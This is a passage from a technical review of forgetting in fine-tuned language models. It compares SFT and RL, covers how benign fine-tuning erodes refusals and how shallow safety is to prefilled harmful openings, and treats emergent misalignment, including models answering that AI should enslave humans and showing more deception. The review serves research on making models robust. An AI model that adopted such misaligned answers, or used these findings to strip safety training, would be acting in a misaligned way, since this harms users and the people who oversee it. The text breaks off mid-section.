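*RL's Razor* is the best-known attempt to predict forgetting from drift. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For SFT on maths, they sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1 and kept one with the right final answer. For chemistry, they did the same with GPT-4o. RL used the same prompts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It had no KL penalty, so the reward did not penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

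Any single comparison would depend on the training settings, so they trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings. They then compared the models for which no other run did better on both the new task and the old benchmarks. With RL, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, those scores fell, most sharply in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some of the old abilities at first but lost them quickly as it approached its highest accuracy on the new task. Researchers disagree about whether lower learning rates would close the gap.

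When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on chemistry with larger models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, scores on earlier tasks started higher, but the trade-off between learning chemistry and keeping earlier abilities remained. In Harmon's survey of ordinary post-training, by contrast, larger models tended to forget less.

#### The toy task

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity (even or odd). For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. This imitates a language model prompt that has several good answers.

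They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes in FashionMNIST pictures, with 500 images for each. Then they fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any correct answer. Each method produced about 500 results, including checkpoints from the middle of training.

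The methods differed in how much they forgot at a given accuracy, but when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL(base, new) on the digit task, the results for SFT and RL fell on one curve. A quadratic curve had an R² of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, the figure was 0.71. Other measures did less well in the toy task:

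| What changed between the base and the fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| Answers: KL(base, new) | 0.96 |
| Answers: KL(new, base) | 0.93 |
| Answers: total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Activations inside the network, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Changes in the weights were a poor guide to forgetting, because some networks changed a lot without forgetting and others forgot after small changes. The number of weights that change can also be misleading. Earlier research had reported that RL changes relatively few weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a number format that rounds away very small updates. With a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the network and the models performed just as well.

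#### An SFT dataset that forgot less than RL

To test whether drift causes forgetting or is only correlated with it, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the drift directly. For each image, they computed the always-correct distribution closest to the base network's own and drew the SFT labels from it. As in the earlier example with four answers, this distribution keeps only the correct answers, in the base network's proportions. If the base network gave all five even digits the same probability for an image of a 4, the labels would use each of them a fifth of the time instead of always using 0.

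SFT on the special dataset caused less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. So in the toy task, the source of the labels mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. RL usually stays close to the base model because it trains on answers the model already gives. SFT can stay just as close if its answers come from a suitable distribution, but for language models nobody can calculate the ideal distribution exactly.

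The proposed law uses KL(base, new), measured on the new task. The mathematical argument for why RL stays close to the base model uses the opposite direction, KL(new, base), so it doesn't establish the law. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger change on the new task should damage unrelated abilities.

### Evidence against a simple law

Chen and colleagues tested the law in an appendix, with two small models and three new tasks. They estimated KL(base, new) from 100 evaluation examples. As the law predicts, RL had the smallest KL and the smallest drop on every task. But across all 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation between KL and the drop was only 0.52, so KL accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the drop.

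The law did worst in a comparison of two kinds of SFT, one on correct answers that the model had generated before training and one on a larger model's answers.

| Model and new task | Own answers: KL | Own answers: drop | Larger model's answers: KL | Larger model's answers: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 |
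| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

In four of the six rows, the model with the higher KL forgot less. Some of these differences are small and the KL estimates are noisy, so no single row refutes the law. The differences between tasks are harder to dismiss. The Qwen model lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 after training on knowledge questions, but only 3 points at a KL of 25.0 after training on instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL limit that was safe for one dataset will be safe for another.

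The study of news-style passages also tested the law on two models and two sets of documents. On the passages, higher KL went with more forgetting, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.54. On biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative (−0.40, −0.54 and −0.55) and the fourth was 0.39. Each correlation is based on only six training runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be unlikely to arise by chance. These results therefore neither support the law nor count for much against it.

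In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) describes two models that drifted almost the same distance from the base model, though one kept much more of its earlier abilities. Nie fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on school maths problems and deliberately trained one copy too hard, with five epochs and a high learning rate. This copy became worse at maths and retained 82.6 per cent of its earlier scores on two other benchmarks. Nie then used it as the teacher for on-policy distillation, in which it continued answers that a student model had begun. The student retained 95.2 per cent of its earlier scores and was also better at maths than its teacher. Drift was 0.01093 for the teacher and 0.01092 for the student.

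Nie's explanation is that the source of the text before each trained token matters. The damaged copy trained on the demonstrators' partial answers, while the student trained on its own. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test the KL law directly. Nie measured drift with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of two sets of texts. Here, the features were based on the words in the texts. This measure could easily miss a difference that KL would detect. The study also covers only one very small model.

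Drift can also be measured inside the network. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares SFT and RL on science questions, using a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. SFT learned the task faster but did more damage to the base model's circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together. Such damage might explain forgetting that KL measured on the new task doesn't detect, but results from one model and one task aren't enough to establish this.

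KL is still useful for comparing training runs on the same new task, because developers can measure it without old benchmarks and can use it to spot trouble early. But they can't tell from the KL which abilities have survived.

### How correct demonstrations do damage through style

In the toy task, SFT caused forgetting even though every label was correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how this can happen. It separates what an answer means from how the demonstrator words it. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a demonstrator may always choose the same one. SFT teaches that preference along with the meaning, whereas RL with a reward for correctness gives all three the same reward.

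Their model is a linear classifier with two possible meanings and several wordings for each. A list of numbers x represents the prompt, and every wording a has its own list of weights. The score of a wording splits into two parts,

score of a = (average score of all wordings with the same meaning) + (style preference for a).

The classifier outputs the wording with the highest score, so a strong style preference can make it output a wrong answer even if the right meaning still scores higher on average.

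For instance, suppose the right answer to an old question is no. Before fine-tuning, "No" and "Incorrect" each have a score of 1.0, while "Yes" and "Correct" have 0.5. The new demonstrations always use "Yes" for a positive answer but alternate between "No" and "Incorrect" for a negative one. SFT raises "Yes" by 0.8 and lowers "Correct" by 0.8, so their average stays at 0.5. But "Yes" now has a score of 1.3 and beats both correct wordings. (If the model sampled its answers instead, it would still say no slightly more often than yes.)

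Old questions are affected because the style preference attaches to whatever the new prompts have in common. Let μ be the average of the new prompts' representations, M the number of wordings per meaning, and ρ(a) the share of demonstrations with that meaning that use wording a. Starting from a model with no style preferences, one average SFT update with learning rate η changes the style weights for a by

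(η / 2) × (ρ(a) − 1/M) × μ,

leaving aside the part that lies along the direction that separates the two meanings. If the demonstrator uses all wordings equally often, ρ(a) equals 1/M and the change is zero. If not, the favourite wording gains on every prompt that resembles the new ones, including old prompts where it would be wrong.

Liang and colleagues prove that SFT then causes errors on an old task the model had mastered perfectly, if the demonstrator's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. RL causes none under the same conditions. In simulations with eight tasks in sequence, RL forgot less at every learning rate they tried. When they removed either the shared component of the prompts or the style preferences, the gap disappeared, apart from sampling noise.

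The proof covers a linear model whose answers are single tokens, and a real language model may behave differently. In this linear model, the errors also vanish if SFT continues long enough with small updates. Still, the result gives developers a reason to vary the wording of correct answers, and it shows that checking demonstrations for errors can't rule out forgetting.

### Are the lost abilities erased?

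A model that stops answering a benchmark correctly after fine-tuning may still have the knowledge it needs. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued for this possibility in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They proposed that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a carefully chosen prompt can then restore the old ability.

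Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the idea by briefly retraining a model. They first trained it from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. The researchers then retrained copies of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The two halves had no facts in common, so the retraining couldn't have taught the model the answers to the test questions. Accuracy nevertheless returned to almost 100 per cent in copies taken early in the new task and to 96 per cent in those taken at its end, so nearly all the facts had survived.

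Zheng and colleagues also made a Llama 2 chat model comply with harmful requests by training it on ten examples, then restored its refusals by training it on ten others. This is weaker evidence that the original behaviour had survived, because refusing is a simple response that the model could have relearned from the new examples.

A hidden ability can even return without retraining on old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two groups of invented people. Answers about group A, such as towns and employers, came from one half of a list, and answers about group B from the other half. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from group B's half. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered while it learned them, and then declined slowly. When the new answers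 came from both halves, recall of group A only declined slowly.

The collapse happens because every update early in training favours the same half of the answers, which shifts the model's internal representations of all the old facts together. The answers for group A then score below answers from the other half, though the differences among them remain. Subtracting this common shift from the model's output scores removed the collapse entirely. As the model learns each new fact separately, the shift starts to interfere, and further training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and cause the slow, lasting decline.

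Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse when they trained OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tested its recall of facts it had already learned. Recall recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned answers, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. This is probably because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and training never reverses it.

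Even then, most of the old facts were still in the model. Removing the single largest component of the total change to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The direction of a weight change can therefore matter far more than its size, which helps explain why measures of size predicted forgetting so badly in the toy task. The edit also removed some of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited model recalled more old facts than an ordinarily trained model with the same accuracy on the new ones.

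These experiments concern facts with short answers, and skills such as programming may behave differently. A developer who sees a benchmark score fall can run similar checks. If a few worked examples in the prompt restore the score, the model has probably kept the ability but no longer uses it by default. If they don't, the developer can briefly retrain a copy on half of the questions and test it on the other half, with no facts shared between the two. If the ability survives, the developer may be able to restore it with far less data than it took to teach.

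## How later fine-tuning weakens safety training

Companies often take a chat model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on their own data. Afterwards, the model often refuses fewer harmful requests, even when nothing in the data is harmful. Ability benchmarks, such as those for maths and general knowledge, don't detect this forgetting, because a model can score as well as before while answering harmful requests it used to refuse.

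Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. One epoch of training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2 7B Chat. Dolly, another such set, raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent, respectively. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further, but extra epochs didn't always.

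### The loss in recent models

The most extensive current measurements come from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 new models by fine-tuning eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless data. Of the five datasets, three (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contain varied instructions, and the other two each cover a single task (maths in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA). Each run used 1,600 examples. The table shows the percentage of 288 harmful requests that some of the models complied with. The ranges cover different datasets and random seeds.

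| Model and method | Before | After varied instructions | After a single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 0.7 | 53.5–84.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B, LoRA | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, all weights | 3.1 | 40.6–70.8 | not tested |
| Ministral 8B, LoRA | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, LoRA | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |

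Compliance rose by at least ten points in 84 of the 138 models. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up as much as 26 points apart, so a single good result doesn't show that a dataset is safe.

Single-task data can also weaken safety training. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety even in Llama 3.1 8B, which kept its refusals in Cao's experiments. The result evidently depends on the training settings as well as the data.

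Fine-tuning on a very small dataset can be enough to weaken safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, or 25 updates. Unsafe answers to Qi's 330 requests rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. The settings were harsh enough that the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA, the unsafe share was 2.4 per cent after training on 100 examples but 44.8 per cent after 5,000.

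Guo and colleagues also gave the model more safety training first. With either 256 or about 10,000 additional examples, it produced no unsafe answers. But after fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the version with 256 additional safety examples answered 85.7 per cent of the requests unsafely, and the version with about 10,000 answered 59.6 per cent unsafely. A perfect score on a refusal test is therefore a poor predictor of how well refusals will survive further training.

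### Safety in the first few tokens

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the pretrained Llama 2, which has had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. Pretraining had already taught it how such a sentence usually continues.

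On a set of harmful answers, the aligned models' per-token KL divergence from their pretrained versions was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. When given the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models continued it more than half the time.

SFT produces this weakness because demonstrators who refuse do so from the first word, so the demonstrations never show how to stop partway through a harmful answer. RL doesn't necessarily correct this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples the bad openings that a reward could penalise.

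A small change in how a model begins its answers can then make many more of them harmful. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99 per cent of the time and never gives a harmful answer after doing so, but gives one after 70 per cent of its other openings. Only 0.7 per cent of its answers are harmful. If fine-tuning lowers the share of refusal openings to 60 per cent and changes nothing else, the share of harmful answers rises to 28 per cent.

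Measurements of the models' internal activations support this explanation. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the models that had lost refusals kept a median of 38 per cent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 per cent for the others.

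So the fine-tuned models still contain the information that a request is harmful, but this information influences the start of the answer less. A probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other sources.

Guo and colleagues tried to establish the cause by copying activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the first answer position. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those activations determine the next token almost directly, so copying them is nearly the same as copying the output.

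The recovery experiments are more convincing. When a model had been trained on 100 Alpaca examples, training it on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without any training, forcing answers to open with a refusal lowered the unsafe share from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one version of Llama, though only from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in another.

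Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Most of that advantage remained between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer.

### Movement in the weights

A second explanation concerns the path of the weights during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, first trained a copy of a model on unsafe answers. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's gave them a "danger direction" V. They then fine-tuned the original on harmless data and measured how far its weights had moved in that direction after t updates:

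movement(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / |V|.

The movement grew throughout training in all three models tested, on both Alpaca and Dolly, while a reward model's safety score for the answers fell. Movement along a "safety direction" obtained from preference training stayed near zero. For Qwen3 8B on Dolly, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the movement was fastest, then dropped below 1 as it slowed. A developer who checks refusals only early in a run could therefore miss most of the decline in safety.

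Wang and colleagues also moved the weights along V without any training data, and the model became less safe. This shows that V affects safety, but not that harmless data reduces safety only through V. V may also include changes that any SFT on direct answers would cause.

An older explanation is that the loss of safety comes from a few unusual examples whose updates conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. After training on these, 52.7 per cent of Llama's responses were unsafe, compared with 76.2 per cent after training on random examples. The choice of examples matters, but the model lost most of its safety even without the examples that conflicted most.

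### A pull back towards earlier behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes that models are "elastic", meaning that further training weakens their fit to small datasets more than their fit to large ones. Because alignment data is tiny compared with pretraining data, a model that is trained further loses its alignment first and moves back towards its pretrained behaviour. In the paper's experiments, this effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the experiments don't track models throughout pretraining and alignment.

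Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a related effect from the SFT update itself. Let S be the probability of a safe answer. If answers are single tokens and training on one prompt carries over fully to the others, a small update changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) × [(1 − S) C(unsafe) − S C(safe) + D].

Here C is the collision probability among answers of the same kind. D measures how much more the training answers resemble the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones. Huang and colleagues call D the driving force and the other two terms together the rebound force.

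Suppose S is 0.9 and the model has ten equally likely unsafe answers, so C(unsafe) is 0.1. If the model always refuses in the same words, C(safe) is 1 and the rebound force is 0.01 − 0.90 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely refusals instead, the force is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. A single stock refusal loses the most because an SFT update lowers each token's score in proportion to its probability. In the paper's experiments, less varied training data led to stronger reversals, which is another reason to vary the wording of demonstrations.

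This rebound works against whatever the model currently favours, rather than specifically returning it to pretraining, so a strongly misaligned model is just as easy to reverse. The theory also predicts that a model will relearn safety faster than it first learned it. Huang and colleagues observed this, and it fits Guo's recovery with ten examples. The theory assumes small updates and a stable pattern of influence between prompts, so it may not describe long or aggressive training.

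The three explanations are compatible, because a shift in the weights could undo the shallow change that safety training makes to the start of answers. The evidence that safety training is shallow is the strongest, because it includes experiments that intervene directly on the answers.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model volunteer harmful ideas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in their *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no comment on the flaws. They then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to rate the harm in each answer and excluded incoherent answers.

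The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training answers imply.

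This differs from the loss of refusals, because the models trained on insecure code still mostly refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests didn't show the same broad misalignment. A refusal test could therefore miss the problem. The effect also appeared in a pretrained Qwen model that had never had safety training, so a loss of safety training can't be the whole cause. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning of this kind strengthens internal features, including one for a "toxic persona", which then become active on unrelated questions.

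Later studies confirm the effect but suggest it is less uniform. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misalignment rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent after narrow training on medical, financial and sports data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with model size, in contrast to Betley's results. Deception increased most consistently, and all the models became less coherent. Two models with the same overall rate could behave quite differently, so that rate alone doesn't adequately describe a model's misalignment.

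*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once largely because their answers differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths matched, the misalignment no longer went away so quickly. Susceptibility may also depend on the original model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answers to a question would be afterwards.

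Stopping fine-tuning early is unlikely to help, because in Betley's experiments misalignment kept growing as the model improved at the narrow task. Checking the quality of the answers in the training data is more promising. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples contained insecure code.

### Screening the data

Harmless examples that weaken refusals pass ordinary content filters. Wang and colleagues therefore score the update that each example would cause. For each weight matrix m, let uₘ be that update, scaled to length 1, and let dₘ and sₘ be the danger and safety directions. The score is

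risk = Σₘ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ).

They ranked the examples in each dataset by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from highest to lowest, and trained a separate model on each. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after training on Dolly.

| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

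Scoring requires two extra training runs to obtain the directions and a gradient for every example. It also works much less well from a badly chosen starting point. A developer can reduce the computation by scoring with a small model, since scores from Qwen3 8B also ranked the data correctly for Qwen3 32B. An ordinary reward model is simpler still. It separated the highest and lowest groups by 44 points on average, against 50 for the new method, but usually ranked the groups in between wrongly. Low-risk examples may not be the ones that teach the task best, so the developer should also test how well the model learns the task from them.

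### Adding safety demonstrations

In 2023, Qi and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful requests into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of answers with the worst rating fell from 31.8 per cent without these safety examples to 21.8 with 250, 19.7 with 500 and 22.1 with 1,000. Adding the examples takes little effort, but even the best result was far above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning.

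Guo's 10 to 50 examples worked much better, perhaps because the model was trained on them after the ordinary data rather than on a mix of the two. The models mostly kept their abilities, although one version of Llama lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A short final round of safety training is therefore worth trying if the developer also checks whether the model has started refusing harmless requests, but it won't protect the model from later fine-tuning.

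### Preparing a model before release

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to provide that protection in advance. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward of the current policy π. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward of any policy Q with KL(Q, π) ≤ ρ, where the limit ρ stands for how far later fine-tuning might move the model. Nobody could train against every such policy, but the problem reduces to maximising

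−λ ln E[exp(−r / λ)],

where r is the reward of an answer sampled from π, and a smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. (The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model still applies.) Suppose λ is 0.2. A policy whose reward is always 0.90 scores 0.90. One that gets 1 for 95 per cent of its answers and 0 for the rest has a higher average, 0.95, but scores only 0.58. Later training could easily make its rare bad answers common.

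Researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models with about seven billion parameters on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO, a common RL algorithm, or FRPO, a modified version of it. After SFT on Alpaca or GSM8K, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. For Mistral, the advantage held across 48 combinations of data, learning rate and other settings. The FRPO and GRPO models learned the new task about equally well. Mistral reached 56.2 per cent on GSM8K with FRPO and 55.5 per cent with GRPO.

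FRPO needs no more computation than GRPO, but the developer has to choose λ, and a low value can slightly reduce the gain in helpfulness from later RL. FRPO slows the loss of safety but does not prevent it, and only the original developer can apply it, before release. It can also protect abilities. Two maths models, one trained with FRPO and the other with GRPO, each solved 73 per cent of a set of hard problems. After SFT on code, the FRPO model still solved 64.5 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for the GRPO model.

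## Limiting drift while keeping a fixed dataset

FRPO protects a model before its release. Someone who fine-tunes a released model can also limit the damage, even without new demonstrations. The simplest option is a lower learning rate, though training then needs more updates to reach the same result. The other remedies change which weights can change, what else the model trains on, how each token counts toward the loss, how the demonstrations are worded, or which model gives the final answer.

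### Restricting the weights

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a small trained matrix to each frozen weight matrix W. If W has d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

W + γAB,

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scale. B starts at zero, so at first the model is identical to the base model. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be, because the addition has to pass the layer's input through only r numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which saves a lot of memory.

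LoRA's reputation for limiting forgetting dates from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on programming instructions, then tested it on common sense and school science to measure forgetting. The model averaged 41.4 per cent after full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, and 50.9 per cent after LoRA at rank 64. But the LoRA model learned less. It solved 41.7 per cent of the programming test problems after four epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7 per cent at its best. At rank 256, LoRA matched that score and still forgot less. In maths, however, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

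Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found that the result depends on the learning rate. The earlier study had used the rate at which each method learned best, but full fine-tuning also forgets less at a lower rate. When Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints from a range of learning rates, they could always find a fully fine-tuned model that beat a given LoRA model on both learning and forgetting. This held for GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. (The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.)

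Other comparisons disagree on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model learned the same number of new answers with both methods. On medical exam questions, the model then lost 50 per cent of the answers it had previously got right with LoRA, and 46 per cent with full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both fitted the new data equally well, but that it could forget more at high learning rates. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train only a few parameters, and found that LoRA forgot least in nine of 12 settings.

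LoRA is therefore a good way to save memory, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to prevent forgetting or, as Cao's experiments showed, to preserve refusals.

### Replaying old material

A more direct way to keep old behaviour is to go on training it. Replay mixes old material into the new training data, with the loss

L = L(new demonstrations) + λ L(old material),

where a larger λ gives more weight to the old material. The difficulty is that most developers of open models don't publish their training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* shows that text generated by the base model can take its place, since a language model's samples resemble the data it learned from.

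The loss on the old material can be the usual next-token loss or KL(base, new), computed at each position. If that material was sampled from the base model, both losses move the weights in the same direction on average. The KL loss is less noisy because it uses the base model's probabilities for every possible token instead of one sampled token.

A chat model normally responds to a user's request, and nobody knows which requests would cover everything it has learned. The researchers solved this by giving Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker for the start of a text. The model generated passages like those in pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. The researchers used these passages for replay while fine-tuning the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Fine-tuning without replay lowered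 the model's scores on three tests of knowledge and science, but the KL penalty prevented nearly all of this loss.

The KL penalty worked just as well on public pretraining data from OLMo 3. Using the next-token loss on the same data caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because this loss makes the model learn another unfamiliar dataset, while the KL penalty only trains it to keep its predictions unchanged.

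Replay can't help much if the model has no room left for new information. In one experiment, a model with six million parameters that had been trained on 17,000 tokens of English per parameter couldn't learn Spanish without getting worse at English, while a model of the same size trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish and keep its English. Replay also adds computation, because in most of these experiments each update used one batch of new data and one of old. However, it made higher learning rates safe, which shortened training.

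A developer who still has old prompts can use them too. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, teach a model several tasks in sequence. Before each new task, their method does the following:

1. The current model answers prompts from the earlier tasks.
2. A program scores the answers, with the same measure that the task's own test uses.
3. The best answers join the new demonstrations for ordinary SFT.

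They tested this on eight tasks with 5,000 demonstrations each, ranging from meeting summaries to Python code. With plain SFT, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model lost an average of 13.9 points on each earlier task by the end of the sequence. Adding 50 of the old demonstrations to each new task reduced the drop to 4.3 points. Adding 50 of the model's own best answers instead reduced it to 2.3, and adding 500 reduced it to 0.7.

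The paper attributes the advantage over ordinary replay to the answers being on-policy. But replaying the model's worst answers, which were just as on-policy, caused more forgetting than replaying the original demonstrations, so the selection must matter as well. Choosing the answers with the highest average log-probability per token under the model worked about as well as scoring them for correctness. The method can therefore be used where no correct answers are available, though selecting by probability could also preserve confident mistakes.

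### Penalising distance from the base model

A KL penalty can also apply to the new demonstrations themselves. At each answer token, the loss becomes

−ln π(demonstrated token) + λ KL(base, π),

where the KL divergence compares the two models' predictions for that token. This needs no old material, but it works against the demonstrations wherever they differ from what the base model would have written. If the developer wants "The" where the base model prefers "What", the penalty pulls the model back towards "What".

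Daras and colleagues reduce this conflict in Ambient SFT by comparing the two models at a high temperature. Temperature, T, is a number by which a program divides the logits before applying softmax. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. A higher temperature makes them more equal, and as T grows without limit every token becomes equally likely. The penalty in Ambient SFT is

λ KL(base at temperature T, π at temperature T),

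usually with T = 2.5. The model still generates its answers at the normal temperature.

In the earlier example, the base model gave "What", "The" and "Paris" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. At T = 2.5, these become 0.48, 0.29 and 0.22. The table shows the KL divergence from the base for two possible results of fine-tuning.

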